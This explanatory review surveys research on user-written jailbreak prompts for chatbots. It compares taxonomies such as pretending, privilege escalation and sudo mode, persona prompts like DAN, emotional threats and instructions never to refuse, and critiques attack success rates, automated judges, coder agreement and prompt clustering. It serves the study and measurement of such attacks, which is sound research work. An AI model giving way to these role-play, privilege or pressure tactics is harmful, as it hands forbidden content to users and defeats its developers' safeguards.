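# Taxonomies of user-written jailbreak prompts and the psychological strategies in them

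## What a jailbreak prompt is and how studies measure one

A jailbreak prompt is text that a user adds to a request so that a chatbot answers what it would otherwise refuse. Users began writing and sharing these prompts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at first mostly on Reddit and Discord, then on websites built for sharing prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. In many of them, the user asks the model to play a role or claims that it has entered a special mode. Researchers have sorted jailbreak prompts into categories whose names come partly from computer security and partly from the psychology of influence.

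### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage doesn't teach it which questions to answer, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, people compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. When the developer's policy forbids a request, the preferred answer is a refusal, and after many such examples the model tends to refuse similar requests. Shen and colleagues note that vendors also run separate filters on inputs and outputs.

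Training makes a model more likely to refuse requests worded in certain ways, but it does not guarantee a refusal. Different wording around the same question can make a refusal less likely again, and there are competing theories about why.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that safety training still most commonly teaches models to refuse, but that developers are shifting towards explanations and safer alternatives. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns to reason over the text of the safety policy. It is then trained with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and favours direct or indirect help. A model trained this way may answer a dangerous question with harmless general information instead of refusing, and a test that only looks for refusals would count that answer as a successful jailbreak.

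### What the prompt adds, and who wrote it

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) define a jailbreak prompt as a general template into which a user can put many different questions. They paired each of 78 templates with each of 40 forbidden questions (test requests that the model was supposed to refuse under OpenAI's policy), which gave 3,120 combinations. Because the template and the question are separate, a researcher can test the same question with different templates or with none.

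Prompts "in the wild" are ones users wrote for their own purposes. Researchers have also built programs that search for jailbreaks, and the two kinds of prompt differ first in the access they need. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model and can calculate how a change in the input changes the output, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send text and read the reply. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots have black-box access and work by trial and error and by copying. The best-known search algorithm needs white-box access to construct its prompts. It adjusts a short string of word fragments over hundreds of steps, and the result is usually gibberish to a human.

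Some programs that generate jailbreak prompts use one language model to reword a request for another, and the output is fluent prose that a person might have written. Readability is therefore poor evidence of whether a person or a program wrote a prompt. Studies of strategies still depend on readable prompts, because a coder can't recognise a strategy such as role-play in a string of stray symbols.

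### The strategies, and what "psychological" means

Three of the category names used here come from Liu and colleagues, who developed them by sorting prompts from a sharing website. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, for example through role-play, but still asks the question. Attention shifting turns the question into another task, such as translating or completing a text. Privilege escalation involves claiming that the rules do not apply because of the model's mode or the user's position. Emotional pressure, which is not one of their types, directs threats, guilt, pleading or urgency at the model. One prompt can combine several of these.

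These strategies are called psychological because they resemble strategies people use on each other. For example, a prompt that claims special authority resembles a call from someone claiming to be from head office, which may persuade a junior employee to give way. But the model and the employee may comply for different reasons. The employee may fear the consequences of refusing, while the model may comply because its safety training contained few refusals of requests in that form.

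A jailbreak prompt may resemble a tactic that works on people, but the resemblance does not show that the model has the same psychological weakness. Liu and colleagues explain one successful role-play by writing that ChatGPT "perceives itself as conducting the experiment" and believes that its answers serve only that purpose. Their experiment showed that the prompt worked by recording which answers broke OpenAI's policy. It did not measure what the model believed, so that part of their explanation is a guess.

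### Success rates and baselines

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer, as scored by a stated judge, either a person or a program. The baseline rate is the success rate when the same questions are asked without a jailbreak prompt.

A jailbreak prompt's success rate has to be compared with the rate for the same questions asked without it. Suppose that a prompt has a success rate of 80%. If the questions alone succeed 75% of the time, the prompt has added only five percentage points, whereas if they succeed 2% of the time, it has overcome most of the model's resistance.

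User-written jailbreak prompts can raise or lower the rate at which a model answers questions. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 thirty questions on each of thirteen topics, five times each, with and without such prompts. On illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% without a prompt to an average of 51.7% with one. On political lobbying, it fell from 96.7% to 89.6%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that some prompts had caused refusals. For example, a persona with one narrow purpose led the model to decline a question that it answered in full without the prompt.

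A baseline as high as 96.7% suggests that most of the questions were not really forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a different set of 160 supposedly forbidden questions. Earlier researchers had reported baselines of 31% to 52% on these, depending on the model. Some of the questions on adult content were as harmless as how to use a dating app. Reviewers judged that, of the ten questions on political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. When a model answers a question that is allowed, its answer is not evidence that the jailbreak prompt worked.

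The baseline also has to get as many attempts as the jailbreak prompt. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it later. Many studies count a question as answered if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With 90 attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, that chance is about 60%.

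Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repeated attempts on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta. None of 50 unaltered harmful requests succeeded with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts each, half succeeded according to the strictest of three automated judges, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on their 160 questions from the same model by asking each one fifty times at a setting that makes the output more random. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a method scored on its best result in fifty tries should at least have to do better than the same number of tries without it.

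### What counts as success

The simplest judge searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Other judges count an answer as a success only if it is specific and useful to someone who wanted the forbidden information. Results under the two standards differ enough to change conclusions.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge of the stricter kind. A language model reads the question and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

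score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing in it. The researchers compared this judge and seven others with the ratings of five human labellers on 1,361 answers. On the scale from 0 to 1, the word search scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and StrongREJECT 0.01 too high. The word search also got the order of the jailbreak methods wrong. Its ranking of them on GPT-3.5 correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), against 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

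Their explanation is that jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. To test ability separately from willingness to answer, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to undo its safety training. Dolphin answers forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. The methods that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success gives these worse answers full credit.

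Even a capable language model can overestimate how often jailbreaks succeed when used as a judge. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides failed jailbreaks into refusals and answers that are irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect. Compared with the paper's manual count, widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimate success by 27% on average.

Souly and colleagues were testing their own method. Mu (2026) provides an outside check in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which compares six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. Five of the judges rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would reflect their procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

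The first set holds 400 answers from four models, some of them produced with user-written prompts. A judge called JADES, which splits each question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. The second, harder set contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None were refusals, but the human labellers counted only 73 as successes. On this set, JADES agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time, StrongREJECT 93.0%, and JailbreakBench, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, 85.5%. The JailbreakBench result is weaker than it looks, because a judge that answered "failed" every time would have scored 78%. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

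Both sets are in English and moderate in size, and the team behind each also designed one of the six judges. The JADES team built the first set, which might have favoured JADES, but JADES also led on the second. Figures for newer models are similar. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 89.0% agreement between its automated judges and human labels on 600 answers, 400 of them from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

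Agreement of around 90% is good enough to tell a prompt that works from one that does not. Comparing strategies is harder, because a judge may err more on one strategy than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues put this in a formula. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a study can expect to measure is

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

A judge's true positive rate is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If two strategies each succeed half the time, a judge that is right about 80% of the answers to each can still report different success rates. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first strategy, it will report 60% success. With rates of 76% and 16% on the second, it will report 46%, a difference of 14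 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

Nguyen and colleagues show how far apart judges can be in practice. They ran eight researcher-made attacks on three small open models and scored the results with a word search, a trained classifier and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Averaged over all eight attacks, the success rates were 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. Three of the attacks resemble strategies that users also employ:

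| What the attack does to the request | Word search | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates it into a language with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Places it inside nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Rewords it with persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nothing (baseline, one attempt) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third, where it does worse than no attack at all. The researchers read one model's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, which the word search counted as success because there was no refusal. Fiction fails completely under the classifier but does fairly well under the StrongREJECT instructions. The table doesn't show which strategy is best, because the attacks had different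 numbers of attempts, nobody had checked the third judge against human labels in this setting, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. It does give enough reason to distrust any ranking of strategies based on a single unvalidated judge.

The same caution applies to the categories themselves. Coders label prompts with a codebook, a list of categories and definitions. Even if they agree perfectly that a prompt is an instance of pretending, their agreement doesn't show whether a pretending prompt that succeeds on one model will transfer (succeed on another) or survive (still succeed after the developer replaces the model with a newer version). The categories may describe prompts without predicting either outcome.

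## Sorting collected prompts by hand

Liu and colleagues knew of no taxonomy of jailbreak prompts in early 2023, so they built one from prompts that users had shared on Jailbreak Chat, a website that claimed to have the internet's largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks. Between 11 February and 27 April, they gathered prompts from the site and kept the 78 that people had written specifically to get past ChatGPT's safety measures.

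### From eight patterns to ten

Three of the paper's authors sorted the prompts by open coding, a method from qualitative research in which coders develop categories as they read the material. Their version was only partly open, because they began with eight patterns from an online guide to jailbreaking. They assigned the prompts to these patterns separately, then met to settle their disagreements and discuss how to improve the list. After merging some patterns and creating others, they sorted the prompts again and agreed on ten patterns.

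They grouped the ten patterns into three types by the intention behind the prompts. Pretending covers character role play, assumed responsibility and research experiments. Attention shifting covers text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation. Privilege escalation covers prompts that invoke a superior model, simulate a jailbreak or switch on a "sudo mode", named after the command that gives a user administrator powers on many computers.

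The paper describes each pattern in one line. Most end with the remark that the pattern leads to exploitable outputs, which doesn't help a coder choose between patterns. The line for assumed responsibility adds only that the prompt gets ChatGPT to assume responsibility, so a coder has to work out what that means from the prompts.

The boundary between pretending and attention shifting is also hard to apply. According to Liu and colleagues, a model given a pretending prompt is aware that it is answering a question within a game, while a model given an attention-shifting prompt may not be aware that it is revealing a forbidden answer. A coder sees only the prompt and can't check what the model is aware of. Fiction is especially hard to sort, because a request to play a villain who explains his plan counts as pretending, but a request to continue a story in which a villain explains his plan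 counts as attention shifting.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Liu and colleagues found pretending in 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%), privilege escalation in 14 (17.96%) and attention shifting in 5 (6.41%). The coders applied 95 labels in total because one prompt can belong to several types.

Only two of the 78 prompts didn't use pretending. One shifted attention to a programming task, and the other escalated privileges by claiming that the model was in a special mode. If no prompt belonged to all three types, 17 prompts belonged to two, and 59, or 75.6%, used pretending alone. The paper gives this last share as 77.6%, which doesn't match any whole number of prompts out of 78 and may be a misprint.

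The ten patterns overlap even more. Every prompt was tried 25 times on each topic, so the number of attempts listed for a pattern shows how many prompts had that label. Character role play applies to 70 prompts, assumed responsibility to 62, superior model to 10, and text continuation to 3. Five other patterns apply to two prompts each, and translation applies to one. That makes 156 labels, an average of two per prompt. Character role play and assumed responsibility are both types of pretending, and only 76 prompts used pretending, so at least 56 prompts, most of the collection, must have had both labels.

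Liu and colleagues give two reasons why pretending is so common. It is easy, because the user only has to change the setting of the conversation, while a translation jailbreak requires knowing two languages and a sudo prompt requires some knowledge of computing. It also works well, so users add it to prompts that rely on another strategy.

Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers didn't interview the people who wrote the prompts, and copying could produce the same pattern. The collection includes at least four numbered versions of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), the best-known persona prompt, and counts each as a separate prompt. If users mostly edited prompts they found on the same website, the high share of prompts that use pretending may partly reflect which prompt became popular first.

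### A larger collection

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 prompts from a wider range of places: Jailbreak Chat, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit, Discord and a few personal blogs. Their crawler skipped prompts with negative votes, since low ratings suggested a prompt didn't work. They removed duplicates but kept every variant of well-known prompts such as DAN.

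The collection contains few prompts that users tried and rejected, so it can't be used to measure how often people attempt each strategy. A category's share is its share of the distinct texts in circulation. Each edited version of a prompt counts as a separate text, so one successful prompt with fifty variants will outweigh ten unrelated ideas.

Three researchers each went through the prompts and drafted categories and patterns, which the team refined into a codebook. Two coders then used the codebook to label the prompts. Unlike Liu and colleagues' coders, they gave each prompt a single category, with a separate category for combinations.

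The largest category, with 218 prompts, is virtual AI simulation, in which the user asks the model to simulate another AI system. The simulated system may be a version of the model with more privileges, a version that behaves in the opposite way, or a different fictional system. Role play, with 141 prompts, involves a persona or an imagined scenario. In structured response, with 42, the user dictates the form of the answer, such as its language or opening words. In disguised intent, with 10, the user presents the request as harmless, either as research or as a joke. The remaining 37 prompts are hybrids.

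The prompts average 293 words, and those in the virtual AI simulation category average 359. A text of that length has room for a character, a backstory, rules about the format and instructions never to refuse, yet the coders judged only about 8% of the prompts to be hybrids. As many as 22% of the prompts in the smaller collection belonged to more than one type under Liu and colleagues' rules. The collections and categories differ, so the two figures don't show that users had stopped combining strategies.

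### What a kappa of 0.873 means

Yu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.873 for their two coders. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Some correction is necessary because coders who both use one label most of the time will often agree even if they barely read the prompts. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

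Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

Suppose two coders label 100 prompts as either "role-play" or "other". Both choose "role-play" for 85 prompts and "other" for 5. They disagree about the last 10, each choosing "role-play" for 5 of them. The observed agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

Each coder labeled 90 prompts "role-play" and 10 "other". If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "role-play" for a given prompt with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "other" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The coders agreed on 90% of the prompts, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

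When the categories are more evenly mixed, the same number of disagreements gives a much higher kappa. Suppose both coders label 45 prompts "role-play" and another 45 "other", and disagree on the last 10, again with an even split. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement falls to 0.50, so kappa rises to 0.80.

This matters for a collection like Liu and colleagues', where nearly every prompt has the same label. If two coders each decide that 76 of the 78 prompts involve pretending, but pick entirely different exceptions, they still agree on 74 prompts, or 95%, while kappa is slightly below zero (−0.03). If they have one exception in common, kappa is 0.49, and if they have both in common, it is 1. Kappa therefore depends entirely on which two prompts each coder picks as exceptions. Agreement on the remaining prompts doesn't show that the coders can recognise pretending, because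 a coder who applied the label to every prompt would get those right too.

Liu and colleagues report that their coders reached a consensus, but they give no kappa. Kappa, when calculated before coders discuss their disagreements, indicates whether other people with the same codebook would be likely to choose the same labels. Consensus doesn't indicate this, because coders who discuss their disagreements until none remain will end in full agreement however often they disagreed at first.

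Yu and colleagues' collection is more varied, which makes their kappa of 0.873 easier to interpret. If that figure refers to the five categories, and both coders used each category about as often as the published counts suggest, chance agreement was about 0.35. The coders would then have agreed on roughly 92% of the prompts and disagreed on about 37 of the 448, which is good agreement for long and often jumbled texts.

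Overall kappa can be high even when coders disagree about a small category. Disguised intent, for example, has only ten prompts. If one coder had put all ten under role play, and the two had agreed about everything else, kappa would have been about 0.97. Separate figures for each category would show this disagreement. The coders also labelled the prompts the team had used to develop the codebook, so kappa doesn't show how well the categories would fit prompts from another website or a later year.

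### Where the two codebooks part

Both codebooks have ten patterns, but they divide the prompts differently. The table below matches them by comparing their definitions.

| Pattern in the 2023 codebook, with its number of prompts out of 78 | Closest pattern in the 2024 codebook | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character role play (70), under pretending | Defined persona and imagined scenario, under role play; opposite mode and alternate model, under virtual AI simulation | Splits |
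| Assumed responsibility (62), under pretending | None | Vanishes |
| Research experiment (2), under pretending | Research and testing, under disguised intent | Matches |
| Text continuation (3), under attention shifting | Text continuation, under structured response | Same name, different emphasis |
| Translation (1), under attention shifting | Language translation, under structured response | Similar name, different emphasis |
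| Program execution (2), under attention shifting | Program execution, under structured response | Matches |
| Logical reasoning (2), under attention shifting | None | Vanishes |
| Superior model (10), under privilege escalation | Superior mode, under virtual AI simulation | Roughly matches |
| Sudo mode (2), under privilege escalation | Superior mode, under virtual AI simulation | Merges with the row above |
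| Simulated jailbreaking (2), under privilege escalation | No exact equivalent | Unclear |
| None | Joking pretext, under disguised intent | New |

The same label can refer to different strategies. Liu and colleagues (2023) use "text continuation" for turning the question into a writing task, such as completing a story, while Yu and colleagues (2024) use it for supplying the first words of the answer so that the model carries on from there. "Translation" in the 2023 paper involves a translation task, but in the 2024 paper it means asking for the answer in an unusual language, so that it looks harmless until the user translates it back. Pooling the two datasets by label would mix different strategies.

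The codebooks differ most on assumed responsibility. One team gave this label to 62 of its 78 prompts, and the other team's codebook has no equivalent. The second team probably saw it as an ordinary part of a persona prompt rather than a separate strategy. A change in the prompts is an unlikely explanation, since both teams drew on Jailbreak Chat. A kappa calculated within one team can't detect this kind of disagreement between teams about what counts as a strategy.

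The counting rules also make the totals hard to compare. Most of the apparent gap between the first collection, where pretending accounts for 97% of prompts, and the second, where role play accounts for 31%, comes from the codebooks. The second codebook separates role play from virtual AI simulation, although a prompt that asks the model to simulate an unrestricted AI also asks it to pretend. Together, these two categories make up 80% of the second collection, and adding the hybrids and disguised intent would bring the total to at most 91%.

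### Emotional pressure without a category

Neither codebook has a category for emotional pressure, but the prompts may still contain it. One opening that Yu and colleagues describe under text continuation is an emotional complaint about the model's restrictions. The coders classified it by its position at the start of the answer, regardless of its tone. When a participant in their user study pleaded for help and claimed to be in danger, the researchers classified the plea as disguised intent.

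Role-play prompts can hide emotional pressure in the same way. Suppose a prompt gives the model a character who will be penalized for refusing. A coder using the 2023 codebook would record character role play and perhaps assumed responsibility, while one using the 2024 codebook would choose role play or virtual AI simulation. The hybrid category wouldn't capture the penalty, because it is for combinations of strategies already in the codebook, and a penalty for refusing isn't one of those strategies.

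Yu and colleagues cite a February 2023 CNBC headline about one such prompt, a jailbreak that tried to make ChatGPT break its own rules "or die". Neither codebook provides a way to count how many of the collected prompts used a similar threat.

As a result, a role-play prompt that threatens a penalty gets the same label as the same prompt without the threat. If the version with the threat succeeds more often, the difference will appear as unexplained variation within role play. If emotional pressure is common in persona prompts, researchers may also attribute its effect to role play.

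Instructions not to refuse also have no category in either codebook. Yu and colleagues took their most effective prompt and removed its parts one at a time. Without the statements that the character never refuses, the prompt's success rate on requests for misinformation fell by almost half. Both teams published their prompts, so other researchers could code them for penalties, pleas and instructions not to refuse.

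### A family for persuasion

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, give persuasion a family of its own. Their taxonomy, from Sapienza University of Rome, brings together categories from earlier work and adjusts them to fit attacks that students carried out in a red-teaming exercise. It has three levels. At the top are seven families:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
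- privilege escalation
- persuasion
- cognitive overload and attention misalignment
- encoding and obfuscation
- goal-conflicting attacks
- data poisoning, which here means corrupting the conversation with false premises or harmful examples, not tampering with the model's training data

The persuasion family has six subcategories: appeals to logic or evidence, appeals to authority or norms, emotional appeals, repeated instructions, urgency or scarcity, and coercion. Emotional pressure is split among three of these, with pleading under emotional appeals, deadlines under urgency, and threats under coercion. The emotional appeals subcategory also includes praise, appeals to reciprocity, and the claim that the model has already answered the same request, so a researcher who wanted to compare guilt with flattery would have to divide it further.

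A coder can now give two labels to the imagined role-play prompt with a penalty, one for the character and one for the coercion. The taxonomy also classes instructions that forbid refusals as goal-conflicting attacks. The team labelled 1,364 conversations from the exercise and found persuasion in 250. This shows that coders will find persuasion when their codebook includes it, but not how common it was in the earlier collections, because the students had set tasks and attacked a different model.

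Some boundaries between categories remain uncertain. A request in capital letters counts as privilege escalation, on the theory that capitals imitate a command, but another coder might see them as shouting and therefore as pressure. Giarrusso and colleagues put Yu and colleagues' superior mode under role play, yet their privilege escalation family has a category for prompts that claim an administrator or developer mode. They define assumption of responsibility more fully, as encouraging the model to use its own judgement and take responsibility for its answers. They class it as a goal-conflicting attack, whereas Liu and colleagues put it under pretending.

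Combining older schemes also keeps their ambiguities and can add new ones. Giarrusso and colleagues match their cognitive overload family with an "attention shifting" category that they attribute to Yu and colleagues. But the name comes from Liu and colleagues' codebook, where the category also covers text continuation and translation. The Sapienza taxonomy puts text completion under goal-conflicting attacks and requests in little-used languages under encoding.

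The team labelled the conversations by hand but reports no figure for agreement between coders. An experiment with GPT-5 gives a little indirect evidence of how easily others could apply the taxonomy. Giarrusso and colleagues showed the model conversations from successful attacks, without the final answer, and asked which techniques were likely to make the assistant comply. With the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 identified on average 26% of the human labels at the level of the seven families, compared with 22% without it. At the second level, it identified 20% with the taxonomy and 14% without it.

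These recovery rates are low, but they don't measure agreement between human coders. GPT-5 had to name the techniques that would succeed, while the human labels covered every technique in the conversation. The sample was also small, drawn from 91 conversations. Still, the result suggests that reading the definitions is not enough to reproduce the team's labels. Two trained coders working separately would be a better test.

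### One label or several

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a stricter taxonomy, in which each prompt belongs to exactly one category at the lowest level. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons. When categories overlap and no rule decides between them, coders agree less often, and two organisations may put similar prompts under different names, so that their results are no longer comparable.

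Benchmark scores also depend on which prompts are included. Maple and colleagues point out that well-known role-play and persona prompts dominate informal collections. If a new version of a benchmark contains fewer of them, a model's score may improve even though the model has not changed. If each prompt has only one label, benchmark designers can set a quota for each category, report results by category, and add up the categories without counting any prompt twice.

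Coders can agree on labels that leave out important parts of a prompt. A prompt with a character, a claim of special privileges and a threat has to go under one heading or into a category for composites. Coders need a rule for deciding which part matters most, and even a clear rule can misidentify the part that affects the model. If every coder follows a rule that puts such prompts under role play, they will agree perfectly, but the data won't record the threat.

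The MLCommons scheme excludes conversations over several turns, attacks in other languages, and prompts that rely mainly on social engineering. Maple and colleagues say they wanted a controlled and reproducible test of single prompts. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the strictest of these schemes leaves out many of the prompts for which a psychological category would be most useful.

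Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), instead break attacks down into small technical units. One attack can contain several units, and the boundaries between units may overlap. Like Maple and colleagues, they complain that existing resources contain too many early DAN-style prompts. They respond with a much larger dataset of 445,752 distinct jailbreak inputs from 14 sources, each labeled by tactic. Researchers can't read that many inputs, so the labels are necessarily less detailed than those of a team that spent weeks on 78 prompts.

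The better rule depends on the research question. A benchmark that has to report one number per category benefits from single labels. A study of whether threats make role-play prompts more effective needs multiple labels, because it has to compare role-play prompts with and without threats. Researchers can still measure agreement on multiple labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculating a kappa for it, although rare labels will produce the unstable values described above.

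### Classifying prompts by how they are built

The schemes also differ in what they classify. "Pretending" describes what the user asks the model to do, "disguised intent" describes what the user conceals, and "cognitive overload" describes a supposed effect on the model. Some taxonomies also sort attacks by the harm they aim at or the access they require. A prompt can consistently have one label of each kind, so some disputes about its correct category are about which property to classify by.

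Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, try to settle on a single question. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but each can happen without the other. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection, though it may not touch the model's safety training. A user who gets a forbidden answer from a bare model has jailbroken it without overriding anyone's instructions.

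PIAtlas sorts attacks only by how their text is built. It leaves aside the content of the request, the route by which the text reaches the model and the method that produced it. There are six classes, and each concerns one part of the text that an attacker can change while the request stays the same:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily an inspection can read it
- the reason to comply
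- the situation, such as a world or a role
- the form of the response

Most of Liu and colleagues' patterns would fit somewhere in this list, which suggests that they too mainly describe how a prompt is built. Character role play changes the situation, and supplying a text to continue changes the form of the response. A claim to be in sudo mode could change the apparent source of the instruction or the situation, depending on its wording. Emotional pressure would fit under the reason to comply, because a threat or plea adds a reason without changing the role or the question. The definitions therefore separate a character from the penalty attached to it, a distinction that coders could not record with the two early codebooks.

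Damianakis and Psounis also place the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes on this single dimension. They find that these schemes spread information about construction across categories meant for other purposes. Their own corpus merges twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions. A language model labelled several thousand of them, citing the words that supported each label, and people verified the labels. Attacks usually combined several techniques, but these came from only a few of the six classes. This supports giving each attack multiple labels, at least for injections.

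Some evidence suggests that the classes correspond to regularities in the text. Damianakis and Psounis used an encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. They instructed it to represent how a prompt is built, then grouped the results without using any labels. The groups' agreement with the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, and it was clearly lower without the instruction. The evidence is indirect for jailbreaks because the corpus leaves out benchmarks devoted to them, although it includes personas and bans on refusal where these recur in injections.

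### Agreement and prediction

Two coders would agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) on whether each prompt begins with a vowel, but that label would be useless for predicting whether a prompt succeeds. For a category to predict success, the collection must also contain enough prompts both with and without the label, and prompts that share the label must have more similar results than prompts that don't.

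Liu and colleagues' pretending type fails the first condition. With 76 prompts on one side and two on the other, any comparison depends on those two prompts, and either could be unusual for reasons unrelated to its type. Their smaller patterns have the same problem. For example, the success rate they report for translation is based on one prompt.

The second condition is also in doubt. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of DAN from the same collection, both classed as pretending prompts, on the same forty questions five times each. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200. Because both prompts have the same type, the type cannot explain the difference.

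Yu and colleagues' categories are better suited to a comparison, since four of the five contain at least 37 prompts. But many of those prompts are variants of one another, so a category of 218 prompts provides less evidence than 218 independent texts would. A fair test of prediction would fix the codebook first and then apply it to prompts that weren't used to develop it. It would also have to count families of copied prompts rather than individual prompts, because fifty edits of one text are closer to one observation than to fifty.

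## Grouping prompts by shared text and tracing their spread

Shen and colleagues found families of copied prompts by comparing the texts of prompts that users had shared. Between December 2022 and December 2023, they collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreak prompts. The rest were ordinary prompts, such as ones that make a chatbot act as a translator or a storyteller.

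The researchers identified jailbreak prompts mostly by how users had already sorted them. On Reddit and Discord, they relied on tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass". They counted everything on Jailbreak Chat as a jailbreak prompt. On AIPRM, a browser extension with a shared prompt library, they looked for the word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text.

Since users can tag prompts wrongly, three labellers independently checked 400 prompts, 200 classed as jailbreaks and 200 as ordinary prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.925. That is very high, but they only judged whether each prompt was a jailbreak, so it doesn't show how reliably people can tell strategies apart. Kappa also measures only the labellers' agreement with each other, so a high value doesn't show that the users' tags were right.

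### From 1,405 texts to 131 groups

The grouping starts from edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three edits: replace the k with an s, replace the e with an i, and add a g. Long texts usually need more edits than short ones, so researchers scale the count by length. A common formula is

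similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

For "kitten" and "sitting", this gives 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

Shen and colleagues calculated a similarity for every pair of jailbreak prompts, nearly a million pairs in all. They don't explain in their methods appendix how they scaled the distance. Another common formula counts a substitution as two edits and divides by the combined length of both texts, which gives 0.62 for the same two words. The choice of formula matters when users add text to a prompt. If they double its length, its similarity to the original is 0.50 under the first formula and 0.67 under the second.

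The researchers then linked any two prompts with a similarity above 0.5. Only 0.457% of the pairs passed this threshold, or about 4,500 links, so each prompt is linked to about six others on average.

Next, the Louvain algorithm divided this network into groups. It searches for a division with high modularity, defined as

modularity = share of links inside groups − share expected if links were random

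For example, six prompts might form two groups of three, with each prompt linked to the other two in its group and one more link joining the groups. Six of the seven links (86%) are inside a group. Random links would fall inside a group half the time, so the modularity, which is the difference between these two shares, is about 0.36. The algorithm begins with every prompt in its own group and moves prompts into neighbouring groups whenever a move raises modularity. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

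The result was 131 groups with a modularity of 0.851, so at least 85% of the links, weighted by similarity, are inside groups. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 groups, with slightly lower modularity, so the number of groups depends little on the algorithm. It may depend more on the threshold, but the researchers report results for only one. A higher threshold could split a family of prompts that users had edited heavily, and a lower one could join prompts that share little text.

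Most of the groups are small. Shen and colleagues analysed the 11 that have nine or more prompts. (They also report that 90.84% of the groups are smaller than that, which would be 119 of the 131 and leave 12.)

### The main groups

The researchers read the prompts in each of the 11 groups and named the group. The table below describes the groups in general terms and lists how many accounts shared prompts from each one. Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

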